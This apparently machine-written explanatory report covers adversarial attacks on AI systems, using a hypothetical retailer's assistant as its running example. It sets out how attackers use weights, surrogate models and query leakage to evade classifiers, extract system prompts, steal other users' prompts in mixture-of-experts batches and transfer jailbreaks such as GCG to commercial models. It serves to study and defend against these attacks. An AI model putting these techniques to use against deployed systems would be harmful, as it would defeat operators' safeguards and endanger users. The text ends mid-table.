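# Attackers' Knowledge and Know-how in AI Security

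## What an attacker can know about an AI system

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it give wrong or forbidden outputs, or to extract something its owner wants to keep private. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such attacks, to work on spam filters in 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter while leaving it readable. Interest grew sharply from 2014, after Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel an image.

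Spam also shows how knowledge helps an attacker. Early filters judged an email by its words, so spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words they guessed were typical of honest mail. In 2005 they started putting the message inside an attached picture. They could do this without the filter's code, as long as they knew that the filter read only text.

### The parts of a system

For example, a retailer might run a customer-service assistant built on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and modify). The retailer fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on transcripts of its own past conversations with customers. Customers reach the assistant through an API, an interface their app uses to send messages and receive replies. Two smaller models screen this traffic. An input classifier scores each message before it reaches the assistant, an output classifier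 scores each reply before it goes out, and either can block what it scores. This layering is common. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application.

An outsider could know the system's architecture, which specifies the kinds of layers in the network, how many there are, and how they connect. He could also know the weights, the numbers learned in training that, with the architecture, determine what the model does. He could know the tokeniser, which splits text into the pieces a language model takes as input. He could know the training data, which here include the original developer's enormous collection and the retailer's transcripts. He could also know the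 training procedure, which includes the learning algorithm, its settings (the "hyperparameters") and the later stages in which a developer trains the model to be helpful and to refuse certain requests.

The remaining parts belong to the application. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the application's designer places before the customer's message. The two classifiers have their own architectures, weights and training data. The application also has monitoring thresholds, such as the score above which a classifier blocks a message, or the number of blocked messages after which the retailer suspends an account.

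### Knowledge, access and know-how

Attacker knowledge is what an attacker knows about the parts of an AI system. Attacker access is what the attacker can do to the system, such as sending it queries, altering its training data, or running its weights on their own machine. Know-how is the skill and experience needed to turn knowledge and access into a working attack.

A person can have knowledge of a system, access to it, or know-how in attacking such systems without having the other two. A student who has read a bank's published description of its fraud detector has only knowledge, since the detector runs inside the bank and he has never built an attack. An ordinary customer who can send messages to a retailer's AI assistant has only access if she doesn't know which model produces the answers or how to attack it. A professional red-teamer, whom companies hire to test their systems by attacking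 them, has only know-how before a job starts if the client has neither named the system nor opened an account for her.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish an attacker's knowledge from its "capabilities". For predictive systems such as classifiers, the capabilities they list include query access and control of the training data, model parameters, deployment inputs and source code. The list also includes a restriction, the "label limit", which applies when an attacker can plant training samples but cannot choose their labels. In practice, an attacker can gain knowledge and access at the same time. Someone who downloads the retailer's base model, for example, learns its weights and can also run and change the model.

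Know-how can also pass from person to person through tools. Biggio and Roli give the example of phishing kits, which automatically break into vulnerable websites and hide fraudulent pages there, so people without much skill can run attacks that used to require it.

### The kinds of attack

The definitions of attacks used here follow Vassilev and colleagues. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong, for example by mistaking an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by adding or changing training samples. A backdoor is a behaviour chosen by the attacker that poisoning ties to a particular pattern in the input, so that the model acts normally until the pattern appears. Model extraction recovers details of a model's architecture or weights, typically by sending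 it queries. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data, which can be harmful in itself if the data came from patients with a rare disease.

A jailbreak is a prompt that lets a user get around the restrictions on a language model's outputs. Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with its designer's instructions in a single prompt. In the retailer's case, the assistant might treat a sentence in a customer's forwarded email as an instruction from the retailer.

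Model extraction and membership inference stand out in this list because they give the attacker knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues observe that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, which become possible once the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights.

### White-box, grey-box, black-box

An attacker's knowledge is usually classified as white-box, black-box or grey-box. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters. Few real attackers know this much, and the taxonomy acknowledges that the assumption is very strong, but researchers use it to test how a system and its defences hold up in the worst case. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence to be defeated. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system,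 and may be able to send queries but knows nothing else about how the model was trained. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that every user has. Grey-box attackers fall anywhere between these two extremes. They might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have the parameters but not the training data.

The term "grey-box" covers a very wide range of knowledge. It includes both an attacker who knows only a model's architecture and one who holds every weight, and who can therefore run the model on his own hardware and calculate exactly how each change to an input affects the output. The meaning of "black-box" has also varied. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) points to two earlier papers that both claim a black-box attacker. In one, he knows the full set of features (the measured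 properties on which a classifier bases its decision), while in the other he has only the raw data from which someone else computes the features.

Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's knowledge more exactly, as a set of components $\theta = (D, X, f, w)$, where $D$ is the training data, $X$ the features, $f$ the learning algorithm and the objective it minimises, and $w$ the trained parameters and hyperparameters. A hat over a letter means the attacker has only an estimate of that component or a substitute for it. Perfect knowledge is $(D, X, f, w)$. An attacker who knows the features and the type of model, but must gather similar data and train a stand-in, has $(\hat{D}, X, f, \hat{w})$. An attacker who also doesn't know the type of model, or finds it too hard to work with, has $(\hat{D}, X, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$.

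Researchers call the case at the far end, $(\hat{D}, \hat{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$, zero knowledge. The hats are there because the attacker always knows something. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and, if it sorts animals, that its developer trained it on pictures of animals. Attackers need this minimum. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that runs each program and monitors its behaviour. An attacker who is wrong about which kind of features the detector uses may try to fool it by adding code that never executes, which will have no effect.

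The three labels are coarse. If an attacker either knows or only estimates each of the four components, there are sixteen possible kinds of attacker. One is white-box, one is black-box, and the other fourteen are grey-box.

The labels fit the retailer's system even less well, because it contains three models. An attacker who has worked out which open-weight model the retailer started from has something like $(\hat{D}, X, f, \hat{w})$ against the assistant. He can download the base model's published weights and use them as $\hat{w}$, whereas Biggio and Roli's attacker would have had to train a model of his own. Against the input classifier, the same attacker may have at best an estimate of each element. Neither description has an obvious place for the system prompt or the rule that suspends accounts. Biggio and Roli devised their set for single classifiers, and an application built on a language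 model needs a set with more elements.

Suciu and colleagues met a similar difficulty in commercial security software. Their example is a malware detector with a publicly known architecture, private training data collected from customers' machines, and a mixture of features, some known (the system calls a program makes) and some undisclosed (the program's reputation score). No colour describes it. Their FAIL model instead places an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials give the name:

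- Features: which of the features can the attacker read, and does he know their exact values?
- Algorithms: does he know the class of algorithm, the way the developer trained it, its parameters?
- Instances: how much of the training set does he have, and is it enough to train a decent classifier of his own?
- Leverage: which features can he change, and what else changes when he does?

Leverage, which FAIL includes deliberately, is a matter of access. An attacker may know that a detector relies on a program's reputation score and still have no way to raise that score. Features the attacker can read but not change may even cancel the effect of changes made to other features. In this report's terms, FAIL has three dimensions of knowledge and one of access, and it does not include know-how.

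What an attacker knows and can change makes a measurable difference to an attack's success. Suciu's slides for *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* report results for StingRay, the team's poisoning attack, against Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Hiding 90% of the training set from the attacker cut the attack's success rate by 50%. When the experimenters assumed, as earlier work had implicitly done, that the attacker could alter every feature, they overestimated his practical success by 36%. These figures come from one attack on one detector and can't be assumed to hold for a language model. They do show that a success rate means little unless the reader knows what the experimenters allowed the attacker to know and change.

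### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Long before machine learning existed, cryptographers settled on how much a designer should assume an attacker knows. In January 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. By the system he meant its material part, such as tables, code books and machines. The key, a short piece of information that correspondents agree on in private, was to stay secret. An army issues the equipment to many people, and even without treachery, any of them may lose it to the enemy in battle. The key, however, had to be short enough to remember and easy to change whenever the correspondents liked. A designer who follows the principle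 therefore makes sure that if the enemy captures the apparatus, the correspondents need only change the key. Kerckhoffs considered the freedom to change keys essential, but he also called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon made the assumption part of a theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which supposes that the enemy knows the system in use and lacks only the particular key. Later writers shortened this to the maxim "the enemy knows the system". Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. Under the maxim, a designer assesses how secure the system is when the enemy already knows its design.

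Shannon also answered the objection that a codebreaker often does not know which system he faces. He replied that one can count that uncertainty as part of the key, with a probability for each type of cipher the sender might have used. This lets us measure how much secrecy a hidden design adds. Suppose the retailer's assistant might use any of ten open-weight models, all equally likely. Keeping the model's name secret then withholds $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, from the attacker, while a modern cipher key commonly has 128 bits or more.

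Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computer security as "open design" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). In a passage that Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces for a university course, they say that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and never on the attacker's ignorance of the mechanism. They add a benefit that Kerckhoffs had not stressed, which is that if the design need not be secret, many reviewers can examine it without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough for their purposes. They also noted in a footnote that some people used to military security would still keep the design secret to make a break-in harder and riskier, and people still disagree about this for AI.

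A language model fits this scheme awkwardly because it is hard to say what its key is. A cipher's key is a short string, separate from the machine, that its owner can replace in a moment. The assistant's tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in the same weights as its grammar and its knowledge of the product range, so the designer has no small part to take out and change. The designer can't rely on proof either. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, and that most defences are used because they seem to work.

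### What is public and what is secret in the retailer's system

With that in mind, here is the retailer's system part by part. The retailer has not announced which base model it uses.

| Part | Public | Open to inference | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and tokeniser | Both, in the base model's published files | That the assistant uses this base model | Any changes the retailer made |
| Weights | The base model's weights | The rough effect of fine-tuning, from a comparison of the assistant's replies with the base model's | The fine-tuned weights |
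| Training data | Whatever the base model's developer has disclosed | The subject and style of the transcripts; perhaps whether a given conversation is among them | The transcripts themselves |
| Training procedure | The developer's description of the base model's training, if there is one | That the retailer fine-tuned the model, and probably by a standard method | The retailer's settings |
| System prompt | Nothing | Much of its content, from replies that repeat or reflect it | The exact wording |
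| Input and output classifiers | Nothing, unless the retailer took them off the shelf | That they exist, and roughly what they block | Their weights and training data |
| Monitoring thresholds | Nothing | Approximate values, from which messages pass and which do not | Exact values, and the rules for suspending accounts |

Entries in this table can move left as outsiders learn more, but they do not move back. The retailer can replace some of the parts, though some are much easier to replace than others. It can rewrite the system prompt or change a threshold within an hour, although a stricter threshold will also block more honest customers. Replacing the fine-tuned weights takes another training run, and the new weights may share most of the old ones' weaknesses because the retailer would probably start from the same base model and transcripts. Copies of the base model's weights will remain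 on other people's computers, and no later version of the assistant can change what real customers said in the transcripts.

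## How knowledge of architecture and weights makes attacks cheaper

The base model's weights are the most useful thing an outsider can download about the retailer's assistant. Anyone who has them can calculate the model's gradient, which shows how to change every part of an input at once.

### What the gradient gives an attacker

An image classifier is the easiest case because its input is a grid of numbers. A loss function scores the classifier's answer, giving a high loss for a confident wrong answer and a low loss for a confident right one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each number in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. Slightly increasing a pixel's red value pushes the classifier towards a mistake if the entry for that value is positive, and slightly decreasing it does so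 if the entry is negative.

Developers use almost the same calculation in training, but they take the gradient with respect to the weights and change the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker changes the image to raise it. The standard method, backpropagation, passes the image forward through the layers and then works back from the loss to the input. The two passes take only a few times as much computation as classifying the image once, however many pixels it has. Both passes use the weights at every layer, so an attacker who knows only the architecture knows which calculations to do but lacks the numbers needed to do them.

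The fast gradient sign method, an early attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, took a single step along the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) writes each step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y_{\text{true}})\right)\right)$$

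Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ the weights, $J$ the loss and $y_{\text{true}}$ the correct label. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every value in the image moves up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$. The set $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)$ contains the images in which no value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside this range back to the nearest limit. Suppose a value starts at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, and its entry in the gradient stays positive. The first two steps take it to 0.42 and 0.44. The third would take it to 0.46, so the projection brings it back to the limit of 0.45.

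Madry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points for each image they examined. They argued that an attack that uses gradients is in a sense universal, because nearly all of machine learning relies on gradient methods for optimisation. PGD has since become the standard attack for testing defences. Someone who holds the weights can restart it as often as their hardware allows, without the target's owner seeing any of the attempts.

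### Attacking with queries alone

An attacker without the weights can still estimate the gradient if the system returns a score for each label. He queries the system with one value in the image raised slightly, then with the same value lowered slightly, and divides the difference in loss by the difference between the two values to get one entry of the gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a full estimate takes 301,056 queries. At one query a second, a single step of PGD takes about three and a half days. An attacker with the weights can take that step after one forward and one backward pass.

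Later attacks avoid most of this cost, because an attacker can manage without the exact gradient. A rough direction in which the loss rises is enough. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) estimates one by natural evolution strategies, a method that changes the whole image at once. The attacker adds random noise $u$, scaled by a small number $\sigma$, to every value and queries the result. For noise drawn from a normal distribution, the estimate rests on the identity

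$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\left[F(x+\sigma u)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(x+\sigma u)\,u\right]$$

where $F$ is the quantity he wants to raise and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the noise. He multiplies each noise pattern by the result it produced and averages over as many queries as he can afford. Fewer queries give a noisier estimate. The later version of the work, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), extends the attack to services that return only a ranked list of the top few labels.

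*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) replaced gradient estimation with random search. The attack starts by adding vertical stripes, one pixel wide, to the image. It then picks a square at random, shifts the colour inside it as far as the limit allows, and queries the model. It keeps the change if the correct label's lead over the others has shrunk; otherwise it discards the change and tries another square. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

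The attack was tested on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, against three networks. It could make at most 10,000 queries per image and change no pixel value by more than 0.05. Bandits and SignHunter, in the table below, are earlier attacks that also rely on scores.

| Network | Bandits, average queries | SignHunter, average | Square Attack, average | Square Attack, median |
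|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 957 | 471 | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 727 | 129 | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16-BN | 394 | 95 | 31 | 1 |

These counts cover only successful attacks, but the Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of images. The median of 1 on VGG-16-BN means that the initial stripes alone were usually enough.

Part of the reduction in queries comes from knowledge of the architecture. All three networks are convolutional, which means they scan an image through small square filters. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because, for a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions. They chose stripes because they had found convolutional networks especially sensitive to them. When they replaced the squares with the same number of scattered pixels, each changed at random, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 401. The Square Attack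 counts as black-box because running it doesn't require the target's weights, but its designers knew what family of network they were attacking, and anyone who uses the tool benefits from that knowledge.

These counts are for a fairly easy task, because the networks had no defences and returned full scores, and any wrong label counted as a success. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead limited the overall size of the change (its Euclidean length), the averages rose to between 377 and 1,100 queries. Attackers who see only the winning label have less information, and many of their methods search along the boundary where the label changes. Still, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

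Having the weights also doesn't guarantee that gradient attacks will work. Some networks have gradients that don't help an attacker, a problem called gradient masking. On one such model, a classifier of handwritten digits, the gradient attack PGD with 100 random restarts still left 59.8% of the digits correctly classified, while a single run of the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 16.7%. Madry and colleagues had found in 2017 that their best models resisted attacks without gradients better than the strongest attacks with them, but the gradient-free attacks they used were weaker than the Square Attack. An attacker who has the weights can also run the Square Attack on his own copy. Against an undefended image classifier, then, having the weights may save him only a few hundred queries per image. That saving matters more if the owner limits or inspects queries, because the attacker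 can make all his failed attempts on his own copy.

### Leakage per query

A response that gives a score for every label helps an attacker more than one that gives only the top label. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) try to measure how much more it helps when the target is a language model. They write $Z$ for what the attacker sees after one query and $T$ for what he wants to find out. Leakage per query is the mutual information $I(Z;T)$, the average number of bits by which seeing $Z$ reduces his uncertainty about $T$. If $T$ is a yes-or-no question with even odds, he starts with one bit of uncertainty, so leakage can range from zero, when the response is unrelated to the answer, to one bit, when it always reveals the answer.

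Their main theorem states that to bring the chance of error down to $\varepsilon$, an attacker needs at least

$$N_{\min} = \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. For a 1% chance of error the numerator is $\log_2 100$, or about 6.64. If each response leaks 0.01 bits, the formula gives about 664 queries, and if each leaks 0.5 bits, it gives 14. Extra certainty costs little by comparison, because cutting the error to 0.1% only raises the numerator to about 10.

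Kaneko and Baldwin tested this on seven models: gpt-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried to extract hidden system prompts, jailbreak the models, and recover articles that they had made a model forget, an attack called relearning. They repeated the attacks in four settings, in which the attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with logits (the raw scores behind each token's probability), the answer with the model's visible reasoning, or all three. An attack on a system prompt or a forgotten article succeeded if the recovered text closely matched the original, and a jailbreak succeeded if OpenAI's moderation service flagged the reply as harmful.

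With answers alone, attacks took about a thousand queries. Logits cut this to about a hundred and visible reasoning to a few dozen. Kaneko and Baldwin also plotted the logarithm of the number of queries against the logarithm of the leakage. For attacks that used each response to choose the next prompt, the slopes averaged between −0.97 and −1.03 across the seven models. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the queries. Attacks that merely paraphrased the same request over and over, without using the responses, gave slopes between −0.32 and 0.26. Extra information in the response is worth little to an attacker who doesn't use it. (The paper calls the first group "adaptive" because they react to responses, which is a different sense from designing an attack around a known defence.)

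The true leakage may be higher than the reported figures, because Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small neural network to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information between responses and attack success. They also stopped every attack at 2,000 queries, so their results cannot show whether the same trend continues for systems that take far longer to break. Within that range, they found that less random output leaked less information. Operators can therefore also slow attacks by reducing randomness, though this makes the output less varied.

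### Why the formula is not a true minimum

A simple case shows that the theorem is wrong as stated. Suppose $T$ is a yes-or-no question with even odds and every response gives the answer without noise. Each response leaks one bit, and the attacker is certain after one query, but the formula gives 6.6 queries for a 1% chance of error.

The error comes near the end of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin begin with Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects an attacker's error rate with the uncertainty he has left. For a yes-or-no target it gives

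$$N \cdot I_{\max} \ge H(T) - h(\varepsilon)$$

where $I_{\max}$ is the most that any one query can leak, $H(T)$ is the attacker's uncertainty at the start, and $h(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty that an error rate of $\varepsilon$ leaves him with. They then observe that the last term is smaller than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ and conclude that $N \cdot I_{\max}$ must be at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. That doesn't follow, since an upper limit on the amount subtracted cannot produce a lower limit of the same size. With even odds $H(T)$ is 1, and $h(0.01)$ is about 0.08, so the inequality really gives a minimum of $0.92/I_{\max}$. That is 92 queries at 0.01 bits and two at 0.5, against the 664 and 14 above.

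The corrected minimum still varies inversely with leakage, so the formula holds as a scaling relation. The factor $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ is also appropriate when responses are noisy, because the attacker then has to accumulate evidence until the odds in favour of one answer are high enough, but it is not a lower bound for all attackers.

The theory fits jailbreaks less well than the slopes suggest. A jailbreaker is searching for a prompt that works, not guessing a hidden fact, since he can read each reply and see whether it is harmful. How long the search takes depends on how rare such prompts are as well as on how much he learns from each failure. So for jailbreaks, the inverse relation is better read as an empirical finding by Kaneko and Baldwin than as a result they proved.

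The tests also used modest models. The model labeled "GPT-4" in the results is gpt-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024, and the largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion parameters. The figures of a thousand, a hundred and a few dozen are specific to these models and attacks, but the direction of the effect probably carries over to the retailer. If its interface returned logits or reasoning with each reply, an attacker who knew how to use them would need fewer attempts.

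### Attacks that exist for only one architecture

Some attacks are also possible only if the attacker knows the architecture. In a "dense" language model, every token (the unit of text the model processes) passes through all of the layers' weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides some layers into several smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. The open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it.

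Companies that serve language models usually process messages from several users together, in a batch. In some mixture-of-experts models, unlike in dense models, the messages in a batch can affect one another, because each expert can process only a limited number of tokens per batch. A token over the limit skips the expert or goes to another one.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) used this to spoil another user's answer. The victim's message asked Mixtral to add one and one. The attacker controlled the other seven messages in the batch and placed the victim's last. They changed their messages at random and kept the changes that made the right answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, so the victim's token could no longer use it, and "1" replaced "2" as the most likely answer.

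The attacker didn't need the weights for this attack, but he had to see the logits for the victim's reply, get into the victim's batch every time, and control the order of the messages. Above all, the model had to limit how many tokens each expert could take and fill those places in order. Mixtral as published sets no such limit, so the attack fails on it. Hayes and colleagues had to add one, which let each expert take 38 of the 96 tokens in the batch. When they let each expert take half the batch or more, the attack stopped working. An attacker who knows how a system routes its tokens therefore knows whether this attack is worth trying.

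A second attack on the same weakness steals the victim's message. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes it for expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the tokens that score highest for it until it is full. The attacker guesses the victim's next token and puts it in his own message. He fills the rest of the batch so that one expert has only one place left. If the guess is right, his token and the victim's tie, and whichever comes first in the batch gets the place. If it is wrong, their scores differ and the order of the messages doesn't matter. He therefore sends the batch twice, reversing the order the second time, and checks whether the treatment of his own token changes. He then moves on to the next token.

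Yona and colleagues tested the attack on only the first two layers of Mixtral, which they switched to expert-choice routing, and they rounded some internal values so that ties would occur. The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, using about 100 queries to the target per token. Each message was a single common English word spelled out letter by letter, so the attacker had only 27 characters to choose from.

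The attacker needed the model's weights, knowledge of how the software broke ties, and control over the batch. He used his own copy of the model to choose the filler messages and to work out from the output which experts had handled his token. Yona and colleagues used a version of PyTorch, a common programming library, whose sorting routine kept tied items in a predictable order only for lists of more than 32 items, so the attacker padded the batch to make the lists longer.

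The need to work out which experts handled a token limits the attack. With $N$ experts in each of $D$ layers, there are $2^{DN}$ combinations to consider, which is 65,536 for two layers of eight experts and $2^{256}$ for Mixtral's full 32 layers. Yona and colleagues say their attack is not currently feasible against real systems, but they expect others to improve it and think a black-box version is possible. The operator can also block the attack without hiding anything, for example by randomising the order of the batch, which both groups recommend. Hayes and colleagues confirmed that this stopped their own attack.

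Routing can also affect safeguards inside the model. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that safety training can make a model refuse more often by sending requests to experts that already refuse, without correcting the experts that jailbreaks activate.

### Why gradients help less with text

PGD works on images because pixel values are nearly continuous. An attacker can make a pixel 1% redder, and the result is still an image. An attacker can't move a word 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog", because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries in Mixtral, and no token lies at that point.

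A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and someone with the weights can calculate the gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along that gradient usually ends at a point that matches no token. To get real text, the attacker must move to the embedding of an actual token, which is often far away, and the gradient predicts the effect of large changes much less accurately than the effect of small ones.

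An attacker can still use the gradient to shortlist token replacements. A stretch of 20 tokens allows about 640,000 single-token replacements from Mixtral's vocabulary. The greedy coordinate gradient attack, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses the gradient to pick promising replacements, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. It has to repeat this at every step, whereas PGD changes all 150,528 values of an image after a single calculation. When researchers tested twelve published defences for language models in 2025, they used random search and human attackers as well as gradients.

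Choosing what to maximise is also harder when attacking a language model. An attacker who wants an image classifier to give a wrong label can use a loss that measures this directly. A jailbreaker wants a long and useful answer to a forbidden question, which no simple loss function measures. Such attacks therefore maximise something easier to measure, such as the probability that the model begins with words of agreement, though it can still refuse a few sentences later.

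The altered text usually has to keep its meaning as well, which Vassilev and colleagues list among the main difficulties with language. They also describe an attack that avoids this difficulty without using any gradient, in which a user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. Chatbots that refused requests containing the plain word gave the harmful information when the drawing replaced it.

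When a model accepts pictures as well as text, attackers again have a continuous input to work with. If the retailer let customers attach photographs of damaged goods, each photograph would be a grid of numbers, and anyone with the assistant's weights could apply the PGD step to it.

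## Attacks prepared on a similar model

The retailer keeps its fine-tuned weights private, so an outsider cannot calculate the assistant's gradient. However, he can calculate the gradient of a surrogate model, which is another model that behaves much like the assistant. He prepares his attack on the surrogate and sends the assistant only the finished input. An attack transfers when it is prepared on one model and succeeds against another.

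### Building or borrowing a surrogate

For a small task, attackers can train a surrogate themselves. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, attacked classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different images from the same collection, without using the target to label any of them. Attacks prepared on the surrogates also fooled the targets, and worked about as well when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the images.

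Few attackers can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so they use an open-weight one. They can make it more similar to the target by training it on the target's answers. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, did this for three pairs of models. They collected one model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained the other to imitate them, mixing in some of the imitator's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests. Jailbreaks prepared on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. This method takes many queries, but none of them looks harmful to a monitor.

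### Why attacks transfer

Demontis and colleagues explain transfer with an approximation that holds for small changes to an input. Let $\nabla_x \ell$ be the gradient of the target's loss and $\nabla_x \hat\ell$ the gradient of the surrogate's. The attacker may change the input by a total length of at most $\varepsilon$, and he uses all of it in the direction of the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

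$$\Delta\ell = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2\,\cos\varphi, \qquad \cos\varphi = \frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell^{\top}\,\nabla_x\ell}{\|\nabla_x\hat\ell\|_2\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2}$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

In an example with a two-pixel image, the target's gradient is $(4, 3)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The gradient has length 5, so an attacker who has the target's weights can raise its loss by 0.5. The table shows what he achieves with three different surrogates instead.

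| Surrogate's gradient | Change to the image | Cosine | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| (4, −3) | (0.08, −0.06) | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| (3, −4) | (0.06, −0.08) | 0 | 0 |

With the best of these surrogate models, an attacker loses almost nothing by not having the target's weights. Real inputs have many dimensions, so unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the cosine between two random directions in that space is typically within about 0.003 of zero. If the cosine between two models' directions is much higher, the models have learned something in common.

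The formula also contains the length of the target's gradient, which measures the target's own vulnerability. If the target's gradient were $(8, 6)$, the rise in the table would double for every surrogate. Developers can shorten the gradient with regularisation, a training penalty that favours smoother functions. In the digit experiments, strongly regularised targets resisted attack better than weakly regularised ones of the same type.

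The surrogate's complexity matters because the attacker searches for a high point in the surrogate's loss. A complex model's loss has many small peaks, and some of them would disappear if its developer retrained it on a fresh sample of the same data. An attack that ends on such a peak works on the surrogate but probably not on other models. Demontis and colleagues found that evasion attacks transferred better when prepared on simpler, strongly regularised surrogates, although the changes to the images were easier to see. For poisoning attacks, the best surrogates were usually about as regularised as the target.

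Experiments on digits and Android malware confirmed the role of alignment. The higher the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, the closer the attack on the surrogate came to an attack on the target itself. The neural networks were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 50 units for the digits. An outsider cannot compute the cosine without the target's gradient, and so can use the theory only to choose a promising surrogate.

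### What the two models must share

The two models need to do roughly the same task. The gradient of a classifier that separates eights from nines shows how to make it confuse those digits, which does not help an attacker against a face recogniser. The models' training data should also be of the same kind, though the digit results show that the attacker does not need the same examples or as many of them.

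In these experiments, attacks transferred between models with different architectures, such as linear classifiers and neural networks. They also fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient. One tree classified a digit as an eight whenever a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much harder to fool on Android malware, where the attack could change only a few features of each app.

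An attack prepared on one language model can also work on another with a different tokeniser. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) describes attacks on tools that rank code snippets by their similarity to a query. Snippets altered to score higher on one of two surrogate models, CodeT5+ or OASIS, also scored higher on models with other tokenisers, including fine-tuned and closed-source ones.

Defensive training should make transfer harder because it changes the target's gradient but not the surrogate's. An attacker who knows about the defence can train his surrogate in a similar way. He may not need to, though, since the code-search attacks also transferred to models that their developers had made more robust.

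### Text jailbreaks since 2023

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported the first widely noticed transfer results for jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used the greedy coordinate gradient attack (GCG) to find strings of tokens that made Vicuna, an open chat model, comply with forbidden requests. Some of the strings also had to work on Guanaco, another open model. They then added the strings to 388 new requests and sent the combined prompts to five commercial models. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

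| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
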